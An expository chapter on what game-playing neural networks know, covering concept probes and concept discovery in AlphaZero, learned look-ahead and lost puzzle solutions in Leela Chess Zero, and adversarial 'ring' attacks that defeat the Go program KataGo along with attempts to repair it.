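Some human concepts became harder to read from AlphaZero's network as it got stronger. Probes for Stockfish's "threats" score improved at first and then got worse, and after about 100,000 training steps, probes of the later layers also read Stockfish's material score less accurately. Yet probes could still detect specific threats, such as a possible capture of the queen. AlphaZero may weigh the same threats differently from Stockfish, or its network may store the total in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. A few concepts were almost unreadable throughout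 training. Many of the poorly read concepts involved pawns, possibly because a probe limited to a few numbers can't easily capture a feature spread over many pieces.

All of this evidence is correlational. A probe for "can capture the queen" might be detecting something that usually accompanies such a capture, and testing on new positions would not reveal the mistake if the two also occur together there. Changing one concept while holding the rest fixed is often impossible. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that can't move without exposing its own king to check. No legal change to the board can remove the threat to the queen and leave everything else as it was. The probes show that much of what people know about chess is easy to recover from AlphaZero's network, but not how much the network uses it to choose moves.

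### Two histories of the opening

White has 20 possible first moves. AlphaZero's untrained network gave them roughly equal probabilities, and training narrowed the choice. McGrath and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is higher the more evenly the probabilities are spread:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy of a choice among 20 equally likely first moves is 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the entropy of AlphaZero's first move averaged 2.86 bits, about the same as for seven equally likely moves. Human first moves instead became more varied over time. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, the entropy was only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone started by moving the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play, the equivalent of three to four equally likely moves.

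The contrast is less informative than it looks. Only 135 recorded games cover those first four centuries, and they come from people who could already play. The first figure for AlphaZero describes an untrained network, which is more comparable to a person who has just learned the rules. AlphaZero's final figure may also be somewhat high, since DeepMind added random choices to the self-play games to make them more varied.

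AlphaZero's preferences also differed from one training run to another. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, Black's two main replies on the third move are a pawn move on the edge of the board and a knight move called the Berlin defence. For many years players thought the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it at the top level, and many now consider the two equally good. DeepMind trained AlphaZero four times from different random weights. Two of the networks gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move nearly as high a probability. All four learned by the same method, so a preference for either move doesn't indicate a specifically machine way of playing.

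### Finding concepts that people may lack

A probe can find only a concept that someone has already defined. Probes could detect most of the human concepts within the first ten layers, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either select moves or compute features missing from their list. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for such features without human labels in their paper *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023).

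They represented a concept as a vector v, a list with one entry for each number in a layer. To measure how strongly a position shows the concept, they multiplied each entry by the layer's corresponding number z and added up the results, which is written v·z. The search tree supplied the examples. For any position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and many inferior ones. If a concept is the reason for the preferred line, it should be more strongly present there than in an inferior line, after every move t:

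v·z(preferred, t) ≥ v·z(inferior, t)

For plans that work by avoiding something, the method reverses the inequality. Many vectors satisfy these conditions, so the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours vectors that are mostly zeros. An all-zero vector satisfies the formula as written, so in practice the two sides have to differ by some minimum amount. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on an answer that is better than those near it but not the best overall.

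A tiny invented example has a layer with three numbers and lines of two moves.

| Line of play | After the first move | After the second move |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 2, 5, 1 | 3, 6, 0 |
| First inferior line | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 2 |
| Second inferior line | 2, 4, 0 | 3, 5, 1 |

The first number is the same in every line, so it can't explain the preference. The preferred line has a higher second number and a lower third number than the first inferior line after both moves, so either could be the concept. The second inferior line rules out a low third number, because its third number is lower than the preferred line's after the first move. Only a high second number explains both comparisons. Schut and colleagues likewise used several inferior lines to make it less likely that a vector was noise or a mixture of concepts.

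The researchers started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. This choice favoured knowledge the program learned late in training.

### Testing whether the concepts are teachable and new

Many of the vectors described a single position or something already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They first tested whether another program could learn the concept. For each vector, they collected other positions where it separated the preferred line from an inferior one, and called these positions prototypes. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. It trained on some of them, learning to match the finished network's move probabilities, and was then tested on the rest.

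Schut and colleagues also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to test whether a stronger teacher could improve a student with any set of positions. These students improved much less. The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each group. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector more accurately than those from the grandmasters' games, no matter how many directions were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates pass both filters.

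The novelty score compares what happened in two collections of games, so it might count an idea as new even if a grandmaster understands it perfectly well but rarely gets the chance to play it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a complex new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing material, and that the novelty may be in the kind of position where it applies.

### A queen retreat and a bishop's detour

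In one prototype, Black's weakened king is on f8, on the half of the board called the kingside, and White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack it. Schut and colleagues write that most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. One of the grandmasters in the preprint chose this move. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1, on White's back row, to regroup its pieces on the other half of the board, the queenside.

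According to AlphaZero's analysis, the retreat is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. It seems wrong because it takes pressure off Black's king, and the regrouping is slow enough for Black to prepare. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. Strong players know that a piece may do more good on the other wing, but it is hard to see that this matters more here than an attack already under way.

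In another position, a grandmaster developed his bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, and retreated it to e3 only after Black attacked it by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop ended up on the same square, but the pawn move left Black's king more vulnerable.

A few moves later in AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. The sacrifice doesn't lead to immediate checkmate, and White goes on bringing out pieces. White is better if the pawn is on h6 but losing if it isn't. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but the grandmaster missed this combination of them.

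### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn these concepts. Their four participants were all current or former world champions and ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Each was assigned a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, they were given four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, but without a written or spoken explanation or labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

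The players worked at home. The preprint lists two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. An answer counted as correct only if the player chose AlphaZero's move for the right reason.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%; 44% in the preprint) |

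The fourth player's score is 44% in the preprint, which corresponds to 7 of 16, but 7 of 15 in the journal version. Every player improved, though the third improved by only two puzzles and the fourth by one. Players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error, which measures how much such an average varies by chance, of 0.12, but an ordinary calculation from the same counts gives at least about 0.32. With a standard error of 0.32, the gain would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin. That calculation also treats the concepts as independent, although only four people supplied all the answers.

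The study also had no control group. The researchers allocated puzzles to the two tests at random, but there were so few that the new ones may still have been easier by chance. The players may also have learned something more general than the concepts. After seeing a dozen solutions in which the obvious capture was wrong, a good player will look harder at quiet moves in the next dozen. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players already search for such moves routinely. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped to show whether learning the concepts made the difference. The researchers made this comparison with the student programs but not with the grandmasters.

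Counting AlphaZero's move as the correct answer creates another problem. Its move is usually a good standard, because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person. But in the Ruy Lopez, two replies are about equally good, and the four training runs produced different preferences between them. A player who chose the other reply would score zero. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning AlphaZero's preferences. This matters less for the queen retreat and the bishop's detour, because AlphaZero's analysis gives White a clear reason to prefer one move.

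Schut and colleagues fairly call the study a proof of concept. It gives some evidence that very strong players can pick up ideas from AlphaZero's examples without an explanation, but the percentages are too uncertain to show how much the players learned. The study also tested them with puzzles on the same concepts and did not measure whether anyone played better games afterwards.

### Why the grandmasters missed the moves

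Schut and colleagues suggest that people carry prior beliefs about which ideas apply in which positions. A player who sees an exposed king thinks of attack, and may never seriously consider moving the queen away. AlphaZero formed its own associations between positions and ideas, without the human ones. This fits the research on chunks, the familiar patterns that let a master ignore hundreds of bad moves but can also lead the master to overlook a good one.

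Like a grandmaster, AlphaZero strongly prefers some moves before it searches. In the Ruy Lopez, its network gave one reply a probability of about 90%, although another was just as good. AlphaZero learned its preferences from games against itself, so they can be wrong in different positions from a grandmaster's.

The preprint also discusses differences in objectives, time and computation, which could explain some of the missed moves without any difference in concepts. AlphaZero can choose a plan that works only if a long series of precise moves follows, because it can search again at every turn. A person who expects to make a mistake somewhere in the series may sensibly prefer a simpler move. In the first phase, the grandmasters also had at most about ten minutes per puzzle, and they could search far less than AlphaZero to check a queen sacrifice whose benefits come much later.

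Sometimes a grandmaster named AlphaZero's move while thinking about a puzzle but rejected it for one he judged better, which the researchers describe as overthinking. His prior beliefs may have misled him about the resulting position, or he may not have calculated far enough to see why the move worked.

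## Leela Chess Zero: a network that finds the winning move and plays another

AlphaZero's network works with a tree search, so we can't tell from its games what the network does alone. Without search, a network might choose moves purely by recognising patterns. For example, it could learn to recognise positions where a knight can attack two pieces at once, and play the move without considering any replies. Or it might look ahead, as people and search programs do.

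Researchers have studied this question in Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an openly available program modelled on AlphaZero. Its network learned from self-play games to match the results of a tree search. The program normally searches before each move too, but the network can play alone by processing the position once and choosing the move with the highest probability. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that it reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess this way.

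The network they studied has roughly 100 million weights in 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. It is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each. Leela treats each of the 64 squares as a token, with a list of 768 numbers. In every layer, components called attention heads carry information between squares. Each head calculates how much one square's list draws on another's, for all 4,096 pairs of squares.

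After the last layer, the policy output calculates each move's probability from the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. A separate value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

### Three tests for look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept the roughly 22,500 that the full Leela network solved but a weaker version could not. In one of them, White puts a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network calculates this line, the numbers for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook reaches h4 only on White's second move.

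The first test, activation patching, checks this directly. The researchers changed one detail of the board, such as adding or removing a piece, to make the winning move weaker. They chose changes that barely affected the weaker network's output, since these would probably not affect a simple rule of thumb either. They then ran the network on the original board, but replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the winning move became less likely, that square's original numbers had carried information the network needed.

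They measured the effect in log odds, where p is the probability of the winning move:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In layer 10, patching the square where the player's second move lands lowered the log odds of the first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from patching a square without a special role averaged only 0.55.

The second test, ablation, switches off part of the network. One attention head in layer 12 often carried information from the landing square of the second move back to that of the first. Jenner and colleagues set only the weight for this connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero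 together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. Some, for example, link a square to those a knight could reach from it. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the second move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. This suggests that the network also uses what the piece would do after landing there.

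The third test used a probe, a simple trained model like those used to detect concepts in AlphaZero. It identified the square where the player's second move would land in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights. Unlike the probe, the other two tests changed the network's output. Together, the three tests are strong evidence that the network uses later moves to choose the present one, at least in difficult puzzles that it solves. They don't show how often it does so in quieter positions.

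Cruz (2025) extended the tests to longer lines in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He found information about moves up to seven ahead, counting both sides' moves (the seventh is the player's fourth). The probe's accuracy for the seventh move was low, but better than on a random network.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves. Patching the landing square of a later move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, which suggests that the network compares alternatives. But the results depended heavily on the type of sequence. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured a piece on the square it had just moved to, and it mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate than in those that didn't. Cruz says he can't tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.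 The network might have learned certain types of sequence, which would be more than recognising a position but less than a general ability to calculate.

### Reading a move choice at every layer

The network solved all of these puzzles. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines its mistakes. The researchers read out a move choice at every layer by switching off all the later layers and passing the intermediate values to the policy output. Each layer could then play chess as if it were the last. They held a tournament between the 15 layers and the input before it had passed through any layer.

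| Last layer used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1,082 |
| 12 | 1,356 |
| 13 | 1,670 |
| 14 (complete network) | 2,268 |

Playing strength rises quickly in the early layers, barely changes in the middle ones and then more than doubles. The top move can also change from layer to layer. In one puzzle, the input favoured queen moves and the early layers favoured captures. The top move was then a queen check at layer 9, a rook move at layer 12 and the correct knight sacrifice in the complete network.

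Leela never plays these intermediate choices in a real game, and its policy output was trained only on the last layer's numbers. The steady rise in strength is good evidence that the readout is meaningful, but the readout is not a record of the network choosing one move and then switching to another.

### Solutions that disappear

The readout revealed many puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the complete network chose another. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They used filters like those in the earlier research and also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the preceding moves of the winning line were on the board. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 comparable puzzles that the network solved.

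In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, meaning the player's material balance temporarily falls below where it started. The network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3% of them. The filters used to select the puzzles favour difficult tactics, which explains part of the 87.3%. But in a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones still involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

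In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move its policy output chose. The researchers got these estimates by playing each move and showing the network the new position. At the start of the puzzle, the average estimated chance of winning is only 21.6%, and it rises to 75.6% after the correct move. The two outputs therefore don't contradict each other about the same position.

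### A mate in two

In one forgotten puzzle, Black has rooks on a2 and a8 and can force checkmate in two moves. Black's queen captures on b1 with check, White takes the queen, and the front rook, protected by the rook behind it, gives mate on a1. Black could instead play the harmless pawn move b5.

| Layer | Probability of the queen sacrifice | Probability of b5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.9% | 0.3% |
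| 4 | 18.9% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 27.7% | 26.6% |
| 11 | 40.5% | 35.8% |
| 13 | 57.0% | 8.9% |
| 14 (complete network) | 36.0% | 36.1% |

The sacrifice is the top choice from layer 8 to layer 13, but the last layer puts the pawn move ahead by about a tenth of a percentage point. The value output gives Black a 99.3% chance of winning after the sacrifice and a 0.2% chance after the pawn move.

In other cases, the final probabilities of the two moves are further apart. In another mate in two, the probability of the winning queen capture falls from 88.3% in layer 12 to 30.6% in layer 13 and 5.8% at the end, while the probability of a queen retreat rises to 37.0%.

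The first row of the table also shows a weakness in the definition of a forgotten puzzle. Layer 0 gives the sacrifice 62.9%, but it plays at a rating of 609 and favors captures, so it would choose the sacrifice whether or not it led to mate. Some of the 8,648 solutions could be correct by chance in this way, and the right move is still the top choice in layer 13 in only 43.7% of the puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The results were similar to those on solved puzzles but generally somewhat weaker. Probes found the player's second move in up to 79% of cases, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

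They also tested 2,068 forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which layer 13 still ranked the right move first. Cutting the single connection in layer 12 removed that move from first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, and also cutting a similar connection in layer 13 raised the share to 44.4%. Cutting all the layer 12 head's other connections instead removed it in only 9.8%. The first two figures are minimums, because the information can travel by other routes. Many of the lost solutions therefore depended on look-ahead, but the tests don't show that all of them did.

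### Steering the network away from safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solutions. To measure such preferences, they used the terms for king safety and threats in Stockfish 8's evaluation formula. For each layer, they calculated

preference for c = Σ p(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where c is the concept's score, p(m) is the layer's probability for move m, and the sum covers all legal moves. The result is the average change in c if the layer picked its moves at random according to these probabilities. Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats or exposed the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

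The researchers tested whether this shift caused the mistakes by changing it. Using 10,000 ordinary positions, they found the direction in which a small change to a layer's numbers would most increase a given preference. They then moved the numbers for all 64 squares in the opposite direction, a technique called steering. The best setting, applied at layer 13, reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding those also used to choose the setting.

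On the general set, steering raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to 92.5%. The network solved 519 puzzles that it had missed without steering, but it no longer solved 129 others. Random shifts helped much less.

This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the mistakes. It is weaker evidence that the network had already calculated a solution to each recovered puzzle, because steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Puzzles usually reward forcing moves, so steering a network away from safe play should raise its score even where it had calculated no solution. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their safety concepts were just proxies for captures, checks and sacrifices. That explained part of the effect, but steering against the opponent's threats worked better than this explanation predicted. They steered only one network, although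 forgotten puzzles also appear in the other Leela networks they examined.

The researchers ran the kind of search that had supplied the network's training targets, and on average it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits. The training objective would therefore have taught the network to play the solution if these positions had come up in training. They probably never did, so the network played the kind of move that works well in ordinary games.

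### How far search repairs the error

Leela normally searches before it moves, and the search recovers most of the lost solutions. The table shows how often Leela played the correct first move in the forgotten puzzles, depending on how many positions it could examine. In the last column, the search used the move probabilities from layer 13 instead of the final ones.

| Limit on positions | Complete network | Layer 13's probabilities |
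|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The first figure is zero because the researchers selected puzzles that the network gets wrong. After that, the search can still choose a move with a low initial probability, as AlphaGo's did, because the value output usually rates the resulting position highly. The final layer slows this by lowering the right move's initial probability.

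Removing the final layer is not a good fix, however, because the network's rating falls by about 600 points and it solves only 76.7% of the puzzles that the complete network gets right. A search limited to eight positions raises that figure to 98.6%, which recovers most of the loss on these puzzles.

### People decline sacrifices too

A club player who notices a queen sacrifice may reject it because giving up a queen usually loses. This habit is sensible and saves a lot of calculation. Even some of the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles named the right move and then decided against it. Leela's final layers seem to have a similar bias, which helps in most games but leads to the wrong move in the rare position where the sacrifice works.

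The likeness ends once a human player has worked out the whole line. Someone who has followed a sacrifice to checkmate and trusts the calculation has no reason to play a safe pawn move instead. People who decline a winning sacrifice have usually stopped calculating too early or doubt what they saw. In Leela's network, information about the mating move can raise the probability of the sacrifice, but the preference for safety can still outweigh it, because nothing in the network makes a proof of checkmate decisive.

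A player who doubts a line can also check it again. Leela's network processes every position in a single pass through the same 15 layers, whether or not the position contains a forced mate. The program can re-examine a position only through its search, which runs outside the network.

### What inspection can miss

The tests for look-ahead give similar results on puzzles that Leela solves and on puzzles that it gets wrong. About 2,000 of the forgotten puzzles are mates in two. Someone who found this human-like method inside the network would be right that it exists and affects the probabilities, but might reasonably make the mistake of expecting Leela to play any mate in two that it could calculate.

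A person who saw only Leela's pawn move might make the reverse mistake and conclude that the network couldn't find the mate, although layer 13 ranked the winning sacrifice first. Sandmann and colleagues point to similar findings in language models, where researchers could read a correct answer from the middle layers but the final output was wrong. Ordinary tests of a model's answers may therefore miss some of its abilities.

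In the solved puzzles, look-ahead and the preference for safe play supported the same move, so those puzzles could not show which process decides the output. In the forgotten puzzles, the two supported different moves, and the network often played the safer one.

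## KataGo: a superhuman Go program that amateurs can beat

Search corrects nearly all of Leela's mistakes in those rare puzzles. The Go program KataGo has a weakness that search corrects much less well, and an opponent who knows about it can create positions that expose it in almost every game. The programmer David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and anyone can download it. It learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did, and it chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search. Many Go players play against it and use it to analyse their games.

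By ordinary standards, KataGo is far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimated the Elo rating of its best network at the time. Without search, the network rated about 2,740, the level of a weak professional. With 512 visits (passes of the tree search) per move, it rated about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top human player.

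### Liberties, eyes and rings

A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, which is an empty point next to the group. Eyes are the enclosed empty points that keep a group safe. A group with two eyes is alive, and one that can neither make two eyes nor escape is dead. Players usually leave dead stones on the board until the game ends, then remove them.

Sometimes a group forms a ring around enemy stones. If the enemy also surrounds the ring from outside, the ring and the trapped stones may be in a race, where the first to run out of liberties is captured. In an invented example that ignores any shared liberties, Black's ring has five liberties and the white group inside it has three. White fills one of the ring's liberties, leaving four, and Black plays elsewhere. White fills another, leaving three. If Black now starts filling White's liberties, Black captures first. If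 Black plays elsewhere a second time, White reduces the ring to two liberties and wins the race.

A beginner can work this out by counting. KataGo often plays elsewhere until it is too late and loses the whole ring.

### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues found this weakness by training an adversarial policy, a program that learns to exploit one opponent's errors rather than to play well in general. The adversary played against a copy of KataGo whose weights never changed, instead of against itself, and was trained only on its own moves. Its network started with random weights and had 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights directly.

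The adversary also searches differently from AlphaGo. On the opponent's turns, AlphaGo's search looks for the reply that AlphaGo itself would rate best, while the adversary's search runs KataGo's network and picks a reply at random according to the network's move probabilities. A move that any competent player could refute may therefore score well if KataGo's network is unlikely to choose the refutation.

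An untrained adversary network would lose practically every game against the full KataGo, so it would have almost no wins to learn from. The researchers therefore started it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a later version each time the adversary won often enough. After reaching the latest version, they gradually increased its search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The games used a standard set of computer rules that score the board automatically. Under these rules, an empty area generally counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. The adversary claimed one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game with most of KataGo's territory worth nothing. Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead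 and removed them, but KataGo had trained on the computer rules and was set to play by them. After its last move, it typically predicted a win by about 135 points, but it lost by about 86.

A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely, and a little search was nearly as effective. Wang and colleagues added the rule to KataGo and trained a new adversary, which began to rely on rings about halfway through.

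This cyclic adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days to train (one GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 processor running for a day). The researchers estimate that this is 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won all 1,048 test games against the patched network playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo using 4,096 visits per move, well above the number needed for superhuman play.

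### How KataGo loses a ring

An expert player on the research team analysed a typical game in which the adversary played White. The adversary's opening moves were poor, and KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small group in one quarter of the board that looked dead by normal standards. KataGo surrounded the group with stones that joined up into a ring. From move 74, the adversary enclosed the ring from outside over more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move.

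In such games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture, so it would be useless as a warning. AlphaGo's estimate also stayed high for several moves after Lee Sedol's move 78, but that position was difficult for professionals too.

More search helps KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo had a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when it had ten million. With so few games, the true rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

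Search can correct a wrong judgement only if it reaches a position where the mistake has become obvious. If the ring will be lost in eight moves, a search that stops after five reaches positions that the network still rates as safe, so its average evaluation remains high. KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in 25 games that it lost with relatively little search, and 8.4 moves before in 25 games that it lost with ten million visits. The adversary had apparently learned to set traps that take more moves to complete.

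In ten games that KataGo had lost, the expert also identified the last position from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits instead of the original 1,600, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, it chose a losing move every time, even with a billion visits. These five were selected from games in which a million visits had already failed, so they were hard cases.

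### People can use the trap, and beat the adversary

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search predicted KataGo's replies. It still won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These are low rates, but even the best human players almost never beat those programs.

People were better at transferring the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the Go server KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used rings to defeat several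 more programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

The adversary is a weak player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The adversary then played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. These results are slightly unfair to the adversary, because its search predicted KataGo's replies even when its opponent was a person. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of its human opponents would have helped much.

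Ratings can't describe these results. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, and novices beat the adversary, but the adversary beats KataGo. In the Elo system, a lead of 800 points means a 99% chance of winning, and KataGo leads a 17-kyu player by far more than that. Even the estimate of KataGo's strength assumes that if one program beats a second and the second beats a third, the first will beat the third. This assumption fails for an opponent trained to exploit one player, though it seems reasonable for ordinary opponents.

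### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions that Wu had selected by hand, at first starting 0.08% of its self-play games from them. By May 2023, the original adversary could not win any of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired versions. The retrained adversary won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

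In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair on newer networks and tried two other repairs. Against KataGo's network from December 2023, they found a different trap, the gift attack. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, KataGo makes a pointless move that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo could normally recapture immediately, but here that would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which the superko rule forbids. The adversary uses the delay to bring a dead group back to life. KataGo's network receives the moves forbidden by superko as input, and giving up the stones would gain KataGo nothing even without the rule.

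The developers added positions from this attack and from a newer ring attack to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the gift attack no longer worked, and the newer ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 adversary for another 293 GPU-days. It learned to build larger, elongated rings and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

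Tseng and colleagues' second repair had nine rounds. In each, KataGo trained against the latest adversary until its results stopped improving, and then the adversary trained against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. It soon won more than 95% of its games against each adversary it had trained on, but the next adversary usually found another kind of ring. The researchers also trained a new adversary that had not trained against the intermediate versions. It beat the final KataGo in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096, so the repair gave some protection. The repair also made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play, by about 107 Elo points.

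The third repair changed the type of network. Each layer of KataGo's convolutional network mainly combines information from neighbouring points. The researchers trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, which, like Leela's network, can connect distant parts of the board in a single layer. With 65,536 visits, it played at about the level of the best professionals and won two of three games against professional players. A retrained ring adversary beat it in 78% of games at the same setting. Even the original adversary, without retraining, won 2.5% of games when the new program had 512 visits.

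| Program attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
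| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring and gift positions | Ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring and gift positions | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring | 4,096 | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Training KataGo against a known attack takes little compute and works well against that attack, but the repairs all failed because a new adversary could find a variant that still worked. KataGo seems to learn each kind of ring almost separately, whereas a person who has learned to defend against one ring can defend against nearly all of them, usually by capturing the stones inside before the race is lost.

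Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might close the gap. But finding the attacks takes a lot of computation. In the nine rounds, the adversaries took 18 times as much as the defences. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method, MADRID, which searches for situations that expose an agent's errors without training an opponent. It is not known whether MADRID would find enough of these situations in Go.

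The May 2024 network was the newest that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks the same month, so these win rates may not apply to the program people use in 2026. Researchers still rely on KataGo. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses its predictions of who will own each point to measure the tension in a position, and finds that the results barely change between 20 and 200 visits. Comparing the two is a sensible check for random error, but it can't detect a misjudgement that persists at ten million visits. This probably matters little in ordinary games, because rings are rare.

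### Why rings?

Wu hypothesizes that information about a group's liberties passes through the network from stone to stone, and keeps circulating when the stones form a ring. If the network doesn't detect that the information has returned to its starting point, it counts the same liberties again. In the example above, a ring with two liberties would appear to have four, enough to win the race against a group with three.

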